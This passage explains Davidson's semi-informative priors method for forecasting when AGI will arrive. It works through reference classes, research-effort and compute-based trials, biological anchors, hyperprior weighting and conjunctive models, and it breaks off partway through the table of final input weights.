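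With one virtual success, adding early failures has the same effect as lowering the first-trial probability. A forecaster who starts in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and counts 139 failed trials before 1956 gives the next trial a 1/239 chance of success. Someone sympathetic to a very early start can therefore keep 1956 as the start date and choose a lower first-trial probability.

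A start date later than 1956 may also be justified. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb however long they tried, so their failures would not have helped predict Thomas Edison's chances. AI researchers in the 1950s may have been in a similar position, with no real prospect of success until others had made the necessary advances. If so, the assumption that every year has the same chance of success is wrong for the early years.

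Davidson's simplest answer is to start counting when success first becomes possible. A forecaster who thinks success was impossible in the first ten years can start in 1966, which, with starting odds of 1/300, raises the estimate for 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.3%. Davidson admits that this is not fully satisfactory, because the real chance would have risen gradually from zero instead of jumping. The start date is also much harder to identify for AGI, which nobody has built yet, than for an existing invention such as the light bulb.

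### What past failure can justify

The start date and the number of virtual successes both affect the forecast by changing how much past failure lowers it, so neither choice can matter much if the failures hardly lower it. With starting odds of 1 in N and v virtual successes, the chance for the next year after 64 failures is 1/(N + 64/v). Halving the virtual successes from 1 to 0.5 lowers this chance by 28% when N is 100, from 1/164 to 1/228, but by only 6% when N is 1,000, from 1/1064 to 1/1128. After considering all the reasonable start dates and numbers of virtual successes, Davidson widens his range for 2036 only slightly, from 1.5–9% to 1–10%, and leaves his central estimate at about 4%.

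This also weakens a common argument for scepticism, that AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon because people have been trying and failing to build it for so long. A sceptic who starts at 1/1000 gets an estimate of 1.5% for 2036, and would have got 1.6% without the 64 failures. The estimate is low almost entirely because of what the sceptic believed before research began.

The failures lower the estimate much more for an optimist who starts at 1/2, but only to 20%, or to between 5% and 7% if the weighted years since 5000 BC are included. An estimate of 1% with a start date of 1956 requires a first-trial probability of about 1/1500, which means giving AGI even odds of taking more than 1,500 years. Davidson concludes that a forecast below about 5% has to come mainly from expecting AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years, or from evidence that his method leaves out.

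His conclusion depends on the number of virtual successes. With 0.1 virtual successes, even a forecaster who started at 1/2 would now give AGI only about a 2% chance of arriving by 2036. A sceptic could defend that figure, but would have to explain why anyone in 1956 should have thought that AGI would be either extremely easy or extremely hard.

### Are these the right reference classes?

The choice of reference classes is the weakest point of the method, because the first-trial probability largely determines the forecast. Epoch AI considers the most important part of the framework to be these classes and the later adjustments for growing research effort. Davidson picked his four classes because he could get a somewhat meaningful number out of each, not because they were the most relevant to AGI. He considers all of the arguments fairly weak, but hopes that together they will narrow down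 the answer. That works best when the arguments have different flaws, but three of his four classes depend on similar judgements about which technologies count as "ambitious", "serious" or "transformative".

His reviewers suggested other classes, including:

- ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply
- hard business problems
- the time between the first idea for a technology and its realisation, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, or flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers
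- the progress of automation, with AGI defined as the point at which machines can do 90% of present-day jobs
- the growth of the world economy, with AGI defined as some level of world output

Davidson says he isn't sure what first-trial probabilities these would suggest. The two technologies in the third item allow a rough calculation. Babbage and Turing were about a century apart. If that were the median time, the first-trial probability would be about 1/100 and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 9%. Flight took more than 2,000 years, which would imply a chance below 1%. The gap between these two estimates, which come from the same reference class, is about as wide as Davidson's whole preferred range.

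Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions in the abstract and introduction, with papers that scatter key assumptions throughout, so that readers have to dig for them. Where the assumptions appear is especially important here because the calculation itself is hardly disputed. Anyone who accepts starting odds of 1/300, one virtual success and a start date of 1956 will get 4.2%. The published report, which came out about three months after Hanson's review, has a table of inputs near the beginning, but the detailed arguments for the four reference classes are in separate supplementary documents.

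The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, another reviewer, thought the report was a serious attempt at the question but was uncomfortable with using a single probability to express this kind of uncertainty. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both give heads a probability of 1/2, but the first has far better grounds for it. The number of virtual successes captures part of this difference, because the second person would change their mind much faster after a run of tails. But a final estimate of 4.2% looks the same whether the forecaster derived it from good historical records or from guesswork.

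Davidson deals with this partly by giving ranges and partly by combining several priors. Academic reviewers also complained that his numbers were too exact, and he says that any precision beyond one significant figure is meaningless. Both criticisms suggest that the range of 1% to 10% is more useful than the central figure, but neither implies that the estimate is too high or too low.

Hindsight may also have biased the starting odds. The isolated person is meant to choose them without knowing how the research turned out, but Davidson chose them knowing that nobody had built AGI in more than 60 years. If that knowledge influenced him, he counted the same failures twice, once in the starting odds and again in the update. He has since accepted that this is possible, and that his range would then be too low. He also agrees that researchers' optimism before the Dartmouth conference is some reason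 to choose higher odds, though not as high as Laplace's.

Hindsight can raise the estimate too. In 1956, AI was arguably a new branch of computer science that might have been a passing fad. Davidson lets the isolated person know that it would become a serious field and keep AGI as a central aim. This knowledge places AGI in the reference class that he finds most informative, and it is his main reason for not giving AGI a tiny first-trial probability.

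### Would the method give absurd results elsewhere?

One way to test a forecasting method is to apply it to something nobody expects. If the method gives AGI a reasonable chance of arriving in the next 16 years despite a long record of failure, it might seem to give the same chance to the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone, which alchemists hoped would turn other metals into gold.

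Davidson replies that a sensible forecaster would use different inputs for these cases. No serious scientific field is trying to find the philosopher's stone, so its first-trial probability should be much lower. People began looking for it long ago, so the start date should be earlier. We also have much more reason to suspect that the stone is impossible, whereas human beings show that general intelligence can exist. For a project like a large settlement on Mars, clear signs would appear long before completion, and he recommends using the method to predict when those signs will appear.

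These replies are reasonable, but they make the estimate depend mostly on the forecaster's judgement, and the formula doesn't correct for putting a project in the wrong reference class. In the late 17th century, when Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, a well-informed person might have classed it as a serious field with a feasible goal. A first-trial probability of 1/300 would then have given alchemists a 25% chance of success within a century.

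The more difficult cases are technologies that do resemble AGI, such as treatments that extend life indefinitely, mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson accepts that his framework could apply to other research projects, and he uses the second of his reference classes to check whether it would then predict too many successes. If ten technologies had the same history and starting odds as AGI, the expected number to arrive by 2036 would be about 0.4 with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and 1.2 with 1/50. He thinks that values above 1/100 might produce implausible predictions, but he could not find a good argument that lower values would.

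A related objection is that the forecast barely depends on how "AGI" is defined. Suppose the definition no longer required AGI to cost no more than a human worker. This easier goal would be reached no later than the original one. But it would still be an ambitious aim of a serious field and have a large effect on society, so all four reference classes would probably give the same numbers. Davidson concedes that his judgements may not be sensitive to small changes like this.

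Larger changes to the goal have some effect. The class of transformative technologies would no longer apply to a program that plays chess as well as a grandmaster, and the record of feasible technologies would be less relevant to a superintelligent system than to AGI. In both cases, a forecaster could adjust the first-trial probability and the probability that the goal is impossible, but Davidson acknowledges that the size of the adjustment would be highly subjective.

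He suggests that historical predictions could provide better evidence for some of these judgements. Researchers could collect technologies that people between about 1850 and 1920 predicted would transform the world, including those that seemed crazy at the time, and count how many arrived. Unlike his list of 11 successes, this collection would include failures. Researchers could also apply his method to the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the 20th century, and check whether those given a 10% chance arrived about 10% of the time.

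## Counting research effort and computing power instead of years

If each calendar year counts as one trial, a year in the 1960s has the same chance of producing AGI as a year in the 2010s, although far fewer people worked on AI in the 1960s. If total research grows by 11% a year, it doubles about every seven years, so the latest seven years contain as much work as all the years before them. Davidson therefore repeats his calculation with two other kinds of trial. One is a 1% rise in total researcher-years so far, where a researcher-year is one researcher's work for a year. The other is a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% when he counts years, 8% when he counts research and 15% when he counts computation.

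### Why a trial is a percentage rise

Treating every researcher-year as a trial would be simpler, but Davidson considers the consequence for a growing field unreasonable. Suppose total research grows by 11% a year for a thousand years without producing AGI. With one virtual success, the chance of success in the next year would be about 0.11/1.11, or 10%. It would still be about 10% after a million years of failure, because each new year would add about 11% to the number of trials so far.

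He bases his own definition on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if the exponent φ is above zero, and make later discoveries harder to find if it is below zero.

If φ were exactly 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate of technology. During the 20th century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly constant rate, so Jones argued that φ must be less than 1. In that case, dividing both sides of the equation by A^φ and adding up over time gives

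A^(1−φ) = (1 − φ) × δ × R

where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. A is therefore proportional to R^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ). If φ is 0.5, for example, m is 2, and a 1% rise in total research raises the level of technology by 2.01%, whether the total is a thousand researcher-years or a million.

Davidson then assumes that each 1% rise in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which means that each 1% rise in total research does too. If equal absolute increases in technology had the same chance instead, each successive 1% rise would be more likely to produce AGI than the last, and he sees no sign that impressive breakthroughs become more frequent in this way. He is also unsure of even the order of magnitude of the researcher-years required, but counting absolute amounts would put nearly all the probability within a factor of 10 to 100.

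Under this definition, a field that grows at a steady percentage has the same number of trials every year, and a burst of hiring raises that number only temporarily. If a field growing at 11% a year doubled its staff, total research would rise by 22% in the next year. If the staff then stayed at the new level, total research would rise by 18% the following year and 15% the year after that.

The number of AI researchers can't grow exponentially forever, and once that growth stops, trials become steadily rarer. This makes the tail of the distribution much longer. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 per year, the calendar-year version gives a 3% chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years. Davidson gets a 51% chance if total research grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and the number of researchers then stays constant.

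### The forecast from research effort

The forecaster now needs the chance of success per 1% rise in research. Davidson derives it from the yearly chance he has already chosen, 1/300. He reasons that if AI research had grown at the rate typical of research fields, changing the unit should not change the forecast. He takes the typical rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014.

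A year of typical growth, 4.3%, contains about 4.23 successive rises of 1%, each counted as one trial. A first-trial probability of 1/300 per year implies even odds of success within 299 years. At that growth rate, 299 years contain 299 × 4.23, or about 1,265, trials, so the first-trial probability per 1% rise is about 1/1,266.

For actual growth, Davidson uses about 11% a year, which makes about 10.5 trials a year. That gives 671 failed trials between 1956 and 2020 and another 168 by the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then

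168/(1,265 + 671 + 168) = 8.0%

compared with 4.2% when a trial is a calendar year. One can get the same answer by leaving the trial as a year and counting each actual year as about 2.5 typical ones.

Faster growth also adds failed trials. The 671 failures lower the estimate by nearly four percentage points from 11.7%, compared with less than one point in the calendar-year version. The estimate still can't exceed 20%, because at any constant growth rate, a fifth of the trials between 1956 and 2036 come after 2020. The table gives Davidson's results for several growth rates.

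| Yearly growth of AI research | Starting at 1/1000 per year | Starting at 1/300 per year | Starting at 1/100 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| 7% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% |
| 11% | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% |
| 16% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% |
| 21% | 5.3% | 11% | 16% |
| Not counted (calendar-year trials) | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% |

Both growth rates are uncertain. The 4.3% describes US research as a whole, and Davidson notes that small fields may typically grow faster than large ones. Doubling it to 8.6%, near the top of the range for individual fields, lowers the central estimate from 7.9% to 5.1%. Davidson could not find a direct count of AI researchers over time, so the 11% comes from the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, which rose from 10,319 to 88,429 in the 20 years covered by the 2019 AI Index. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018,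 while OECD figures show AI publications growing by only 3% a year in the decade to 2019. Paper counts and conference attendance are imperfect measures of research effort, since a field can publish more without adding researchers.

AI systems that do research work make research effort even harder to count. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, programs that write and run software, was recently doubling about every month. A count of people leaves out the work these agents do. Counting an agent as a fraction of a researcher would require judging how good it is, and Davidson's method excludes that kind of evidence.

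If total research kept growing at 11% a year and nobody had built AGI by 2026, the chance of AGI between 2026 and 2036 would be 105/2,104, or 5.0%, compared with 2.6% when counting calendar years. The ratio between the two figures is almost the same as it was in 2020, because both calculations move six years of trials from the future to the past.

### The forecast from computation

Some researchers think progress in AI comes mainly from training systems with more computation. Davidson represents this view with the same growth model, but replaces total research with the largest amount of computation used to train a system so far. A trial then happens only when a training run breaks that record. He would have preferred to count all the computation used in AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast.

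To get a first-trial probability, Davidson asks how many doublings of computation have the same chance of producing AGI as one doubling of total research, a number he calls X. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about 5.5 doublings, and total research growing at 11% a year would have doubled about once in that time. Davidson therefore uses 5 as his central value for X. He notes that X could be higher, because researchers also contribute in ways the ImageNet result doesn't measure.

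The rest of the calculation is easier in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. In the researcher-year version, the probability of AGI reaches 50% once total research has grown by 5.47 orders of magnitude, or 1,265 successive increases of 1%. With X = 5, it reaches 50% once computation has grown by 27.3 orders of magnitude.

Davidson starts from the amount of computation that $1 could buy in 1956. He assumes that the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude by 2020. The largest training run by then, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million, which adds another 6.7 orders of magnitude. Computation had therefore grown by 17.7 orders of magnitude without producing AGI. Starting from $100 instead of $1 would raise the final estimate by only about two percentage points.

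He also assumes that computation will become another hundred times cheaper by 2036. His conservative case has the largest training run costing $100 million by then, which brings the total increase over GPT-3 to 3.34 orders of magnitude. In his aggressive case it costs $100 billion, and the increase is 6.34. Putting these into the same formula as before gives

conservative: 3.34/(27.3 + 17.7 + 3.34) = 6.9%

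aggressive: 6.34/(27.3 + 17.7 + 6.34) = 12%

The average is about 10%. If X were 1, meaning that computation mattered as much as research, the two estimates would be 13% and 22%. If X were 10, they would be 4.4% and 8.1%.

More recent evidence supports a higher X. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts past gains from better algorithms at a factor of two to six a year. With those gains, Davidson's method would give an X of about 7 to 17 if research grew by 11% a year, which would lower the estimate. If research grew by 21% a year, X would be about 4 to 9. The uncertainty about the number of researchers therefore also affects the computation forecast.

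A high X can be consistent with the view that computation has driven recent progress, because computation has grown far faster than research. Fivefold growth in a year is 2.3 doublings. Research growing at 11% a year doubles only 0.15 times, which is equivalent to 0.75 doublings of computation when X is 5.

### The biological anchors

Davidson also tries setting the first-trial probability from rough estimates of the computation in human brains and in evolution. He admits that this departs from the spirit of his method, which excludes such estimates. He includes it because the results were similar to those from his other approach. He uses three hypotheses, none of which he literally believes:

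- **Lifetime learning.** A child becomes generally intelligent through computation in the brain. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the first 30 years of life, about 10^9 seconds, take 10^24 FLOP. There is a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run reaches that amount.
- **Evolution.** The nervous systems of all the animals that led to human intelligence performed about 10^41 FLOP, an estimate by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. There is a 50% chance of AGI by that amount.
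- **Brain debugging.** Developers will have to run a system as large as the brain for at least two weeks to find its faults, which takes about 10^21 FLOP. AGI has no chance of arriving before then.

He combines the last two in what he calls the evolutionary anchor. Counting starts at 10^21 FLOP, and the chance of AGI reaches 50% after 20 orders of magnitude. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, was 2.5 orders of magnitude above the start. In the conservative case, compute grows by another 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036, and the chance of AGI by then is 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. In a log-uniform version with the same limits, he gives a 20% chance that AGI needs more compute than evolution's total and spreads the other 80% evenly, at 4% for each order of magnitude. Ruling out the orders of magnitude already reached without AGI raises the chance for each remaining one to about 4.5%.

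| Basis for the estimate | $100 million by 2036 | $100 billion by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and X = 5 | 7% | 12% |
| Lifetime anchor, counting from 1956 | 9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 28% |

Davidson gives all four rows and both levels of spending equal weight, which raises his central estimate from about 10% to 15%. Most of the increase comes from the late start in the bottom two rows. A forecaster who starts counting at 10^21 FLOP ignores more than 15 of the 17.7 orders of magnitude that passed without AGI. Adding the anchors is therefore a weak check on the earlier estimate.

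The start date matters more here than it did for calendar years, because the failures affect the estimates more. Starting in 2000 raises the central researcher-year estimate from 8% to 10%, and the high-end one from 15% to 25%. Using 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1 lowers the central researcher-year estimate to about 6%. Davidson takes both possibilities somewhat seriously. Together they roughly cancel out for research but slightly lower the central estimate for computation, to 13%.

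### What has happened to computation since 2020

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1,700 times GPT-3's total, or 3.2 orders of magnitude more. The table compares this with what Davidson assumed for 2036, including the $1 billion of spending in his final central case. The figures in the last three columns follow from his assumptions and Epoch AI's estimate, but he doesn't give them himself.

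| Spending on the largest run in 2036 | Implied computation | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Share covered by Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 | 97% |
| $1 billion | 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 4.3 | 74% |
| $100 billion | 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP | 6.3 | 51% |

In about five years, developers had covered nearly all the growth in the conservative case and about three quarters of the growth in the central one. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, nearly five times the conservative assumption for 2036. It warns that the underlying estimates of computation are quite uncertain because xAI's public statements are often vague. GPT-3's cost is also uncertain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on AI governance, uses an Epoch AI figure of $2.1 million, less than half of Davidson's. The choice of cost figure affects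 how much of the growth one attributes to higher spending rather than cheaper computation, but not the total growth of 3.2 orders of magnitude.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. The hundredfold fall in the price of computation that Davidson assumes by 2036 would require a rise of only 33% a year. If training computation continued to grow fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach his central level for 2036 in early 2027 and his aggressive level around the end of 2029.

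Growth may slow before then. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027, though developers could respond by using more chips. The leading laboratories' computing power has also been growing faster than the world's supply of AI computation. As their share rises, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on how fast manufacturers can make chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by 2.5 times a year. At that rate, training runs would reach Davidson's aggressive level in about 2033, still ahead of his schedule.

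The largest run may also have become a worse measure of the computation behind AI research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of what AI companies spend on computation goes to research and development. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of a laboratory's research could therefore grow without adding a trial under Davidson's definition, as long as no single run used a record amount of computation.

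### How faster growth changes the forecast

The growth since 2020 has used up many trials without producing AGI, which lowers the chance per trial. With X = 5, the chance of AGI in the next tenfold increase fell from 1/(45.0 + 1), or 2.2%, after GPT-3 to 1/(48.2 + 1), or 2.0%, after Grok 4. But the next tenfold increase is likely to come sooner. It takes about 1.4 years at fivefold annual growth, compared with about 3.7 years in Davidson's central case. The chance of AGI per year therefore rises from about 0.6% to 1.4%.

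A forecaster who updates only the number of failures will miss this. Suppose someone in 2025 counts Grok 4 as a failure but still expects the largest run in 2036 to reach only the central level in the table. That leaves only 1.1 orders of magnitude of growth, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1.1/(48.2 + 1.1), or 2.3%. The same calculation in 2020 would have given 8.8%. If the forecaster instead expects computation to reach the aggressive level by the end of 2029, the chance of AGI by then is 6.1%, before counting any growth in the 2030s.

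Passing the lifetime anchor without reaching AGI is also only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Grok 4 used 500 times as much computation as the anchor, and Epoch AI estimates that several other models have exceeded it more than tenfold. But under the hypothesis, AGI had only a 50% chance of arriving by 10^24 FLOP. Because of the long tail, a forecaster who accepted the hypothesis in 1956 would have given AGI only about a 53% chance of arriving by Grok 4's level, and so would have little reason to be surprised that it had not.

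The inputs also contain some of the evidence that Davidson meant to leave out. He points out that investors would put $100 billion into a training run only if earlier systems had shown promise, and that rapid growth in the number of researchers is a sign that earlier research went well. His isolated person could therefore infer a good deal about AI's progress from these inputs, but the formula treats growth in the inputs only as more chances to succeed.

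## Combining several priors and allowing for many steps

The central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 are 4% from counting years, 8% from research and 13–15% from computation. Counting years involves the least speculation, while the other two methods use more of what the isolated person knows. Davidson finds these considerations about equally persuasive, so he starts by weighting the three estimates equally, which gives an average of about 8%. Forecasters who already had rapid growth in mind when they chose their starting odds should give more weight to counting years, or they will count that growth twice.

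This average does not account for how well each prior fits the years before 2020. If a prior gave AGI a high chance of arriving by then, the failure to build it is evidence against that prior. Davidson therefore replaces the simple average with a hyperprior, a set of weights over several priors that the forecaster revises based on how well each prior fits the evidence.

### Why the weights have to change

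Davidson explains the revision with the example of a red button whose behavior was decided by a coin toss. Each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound if the coin landed heads, and a 1% chance if it landed tails. Before anyone presses the button, the chance of a pop on the first press is the average of the two, 40.5%.

Suppose the first press makes no sound. That would happen 99% of the time after tails but 20% of the time after heads, so the coin probably landed tails. The chance of heads falls from 50% to 20/(20 + 99), or 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to 14%. Someone who kept the weights at 50% would still put the chance of a pop on the next press at 40.5%, even after a thousand silent presses.

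Davidson at first thought that revising the weights was optional, but changed his mind when he found that fixed weights lead to contradictions. Suppose a forecaster puts 50% on a button never making a sound and 50% on each press having a 50% chance of making one. With fixed weights, every press has a 25% chance of making a sound, so the chance of a sound within three presses is 58%. A sound within three presses and a button that never makes one can't both happen, yet their probabilities add up to 108%. A forecaster with these odds could be offered a series of bets that together are certain to lose them money.

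### A case with three starting odds

Suppose a forecaster counts calendar years from 1956, uses one virtual success, and can't choose between first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The forecaster gives each an initial weight of one third. To revise the weights, the forecaster multiplies each by the probability of 64 failures in a row under its prior, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that the weights add up to 1.

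| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

The average of the last column is 9.5% with the original weights and 5.4% with the revised weights. Most of the difference comes from the 1/10 prior, which gives the highest estimate for 2036 and has lost more than three quarters of its weight.

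The revision matters much less when the starting odds are all within Davidson's preferred range. Equal weights on 1/100 and 1/1000 give 5.2% if they stay fixed and 4.4% if the forecaster revises them. Revision also matters less for priors with a late start date, because few failures count against them. When Davidson pairs the calendar-year prior with a computation prior that starts in 1956 and treats computation as equally important as research, revising the weights lowers the estimate from 13% to 8.3%. When he pairs the calendar-year prior with the evolutionary anchor, which starts counting at 10^21 FLOP, revising the weights raises the estimate from 13% to 14%.

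A forecaster has to choose the initial weights as if the outcome were still unknown. Giving 1/10 a small weight because AGI did not arrive in the 1960s, and then revising the weights too, would count the same failures twice. A forecast for 2100 also needs revised weights for every year until then, because another 50 years without AGI would further reduce the weight of the optimistic priors.

Because past failures now change both the individual priors and their weights, the overall forecast is more sensitive to those failures. Davidson checks whether this makes his chosen number of virtual successes too low. With 0.5 virtual successes, 100 years of failure reduce a yearly chance of 1/300 to 1/500. If the forecaster instead divides the weight equally between 1/200 and 1/600, the same failures reduce the chance to 1/550. Raising the number of virtual successes to 0.65 brings it back to 1/500,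 so the correction is small.

### The possibility that AGI is impossible

All the priors so far imply that AGI will arrive eventually if effort keeps growing. A forecaster who doubts this can add another option to the hyperprior, under which the chance of AGI is zero in every year. Because failure is certain under this option, its weight rises for as long as nobody builds AGI. The table gives Davidson's results when this option starts with a weight of 20%.

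| First-trial probability if AGI is possible | Chance by 2036 if AGI is certainly possible | Chance by 2036 with the added option | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/20 | 16% | 7.7% | 52% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

Raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 lowers the final estimate. A forecaster who starts at 1/10 assumes that AGI is probably either fairly easy or impossible, and after 64 years of failure, "impossible" becomes the more likely of the two. Davidson finds such a large change of mind implausible. He considers this a strong reason to choose a first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to choose one below 1/100.

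The table may exaggerate the effect on the estimate for 2036. For example, someone who is confident that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving in its first century has to raise the first-trial probability after setting aside 20% for impossibility, which cancels part of the reduction. But if that 25% already allowed for impossibility, though only vaguely, a smaller correction would be enough.

### The objection that AGI needs many achievements

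The simple model wrongly implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in the first year of research than in any later year. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because it depends on many other achievements, some of which depend on one another. As with the light bulb, the real chance of success may stay near zero until the necessary advances exist, and then jump.

The criticism is correct about how inventions come about, but it weakens the forecast less than one might expect. A forecaster who doesn't know when the necessary advances will be in place has to spread the probability over many possible dates, which can produce a smooth curve even if the real chance of success will jump suddenly. The criticism matters most when there is evidence that the jump is close or still far off, and the method excludes such evidence.

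To test how much the objection matters, Davidson builds a conjunctive model, in which AGI consists of several parts and arrives once researchers have finished all of them. The parts could be jobs to automate, abilities such as vision and planning, or breakthroughs that AGI requires. He compares this to forecasting when people will have all three of a unified theory of physics, a person on Mars and a building more than a kilometre tall. The natural approach would be to estimate the chance of each and multiply them.

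Each part has its own prior, and all the priors use the same inputs. To match the simple model's 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years, two parts each need a 50% chance over that period, which requires a first-trial probability of about 1/100. With ten parts, each needs a first-trial probability of about 1/17.

The chance of success in the very first year falls from 1/300 with one part to 1/10,000 with two. It then rises for several decades before it slowly declines. Davidson finds that the yearly chance overtakes that of the simple model after 25 to 50 years. By 2020 the conjunctive model therefore gives slightly higher estimates, as long as the chance in the first 100 years stays the same. Each column of the table begins with a different first-trial probability in the simple model and gives the chance of AGI by 2036:

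| Number of parts | Starting at 1/50 | Starting at 1/300 | Starting at 1/1000 | Starting at 1/3000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (simple model) | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Two | 14% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 15% | 6.9% | 2.9% | 0.7% |

He also tries a sequential model, in which researchers must finish each step before starting the next. He has no formula for this version, so he simulates it. The yearly chance stays low for longer and then rises further. With ten steps, it takes about 50 years to overtake the yearly chance in the simple model, and from then on the two differ by no more than a factor of about two. The conjunctive model comes within that factor of the simple model after about 35 years.

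Davidson concludes that a forecaster should multiply the simple model's estimate for 2036 by between one and two. This assumes the forecaster has already allowed for AGI's many parts when choosing the chance of success in the first 100 years. Davidson says he did, and that this is one reason his first-trial probability is as low as 1/300. A forecaster who had not would need to lower that chance first, and could easily end up with a smaller estimate than before.

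The choice of 100 years also matters. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1/1000, which gives AGI a 33% chance of arriving in 500 years, and keeps that 33% fixed while dividing AGI into 100 parts. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then only about 0.1%. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that AGI is this hard, but he allows for the possibility by putting more weight on the "impossible" option in his final estimate.

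### When the forecaster knows how many parts remain

The models agree so closely only because the forecaster doesn't know how many parts researchers have finished. This is clearest in the two-part version. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, researchers had a 39% chance of finishing any given part by 2020. AGI did not exist, so they had not finished both, which left a 56% chance that one part remained and a 44% chance that two did. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 8.9% if one part remained and 0.8% if two did. The weighted average is the 5.4% in the table.

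A forecaster who learned which of these was true would therefore have an estimate about eleven times higher or lower than the alternative. With more parts, the possible estimates spread further. Davidson gives a table for forecasters who know how many independent parts are unfinished after 64 years. He uses Laplace's generous starting odds of 1/2 for each part to show that even generous odds can lead to very low estimates.

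| Unfinished parts | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Chance of AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

Each part has a 20% chance of being finished, so the chance of finishing two is 20% of 20%, and so on. The estimates for 2120 fall more slowly because another century gives researchers time to finish several hard parts.

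This is the best argument for a very low estimate, but it requires a forecaster to look at AI systems and judge which abilities are still missing. Davidson puts the table in an appendix because his method excludes such judgements. An expert who answers Hanson's question about the fraction of progress must make this kind of judgement, and would presumably find it hard to say whether, for example, memory and planning are two missing parts or one.

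### How much the independence assumption contributes

These calculations assume that the difficulty of each part is independent of the difficulty of the others. Davidson points out that this is a strong assumption. If AGI had 1,000 parts and researchers had finished 997 of them, the chance of finishing the last three by 2036 would still be 0.8%, because the earlier successes would give the forecaster no reason to think that the remaining parts were easier.

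Suppose instead that every part has the same yearly chance of success. Finishing 997 out of 1,000 in 64 years then implies a chance of about 9% a year, and the last three parts have roughly a 45% chance of all being complete by 2036. Alternatively, a single missing breakthrough might complete all three at once. They would then count as one unfinished part, and Laplace's rule would give a 20% chance of completion by 2036.

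Links between the parts can also lower the estimate. If AGI has only three parts, all equally hard, and researchers have finished none of them, the forecaster has seen 192 failures at the same kind of task. Under Laplace's assumption, the chance of finishing all three by 2036 is then 0.2%, compared with 0.8% if the parts are independent. To settle the estimate, the forecaster therefore has to know both which abilities are missing and what past success or failure at one implies about the others.

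Davidson admits that full independence is unrealistic, but says the conjunctive model is better than the simple one if just two parts are roughly independent. He suggests that later work could let the number of parts be uncertain, or allow several routes to AGI. Either change would make the model more realistic, but neither would show how much of the work is done.

### The final estimates

Davidson combines everything except the conjunctive model into three final estimates, using weights he sets by intuition. The table gives the initial weights, before any revision for the failure to develop AGI so far.

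| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Start date | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% later | 20% on 1956, 80% later |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
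| Yearly growth of research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
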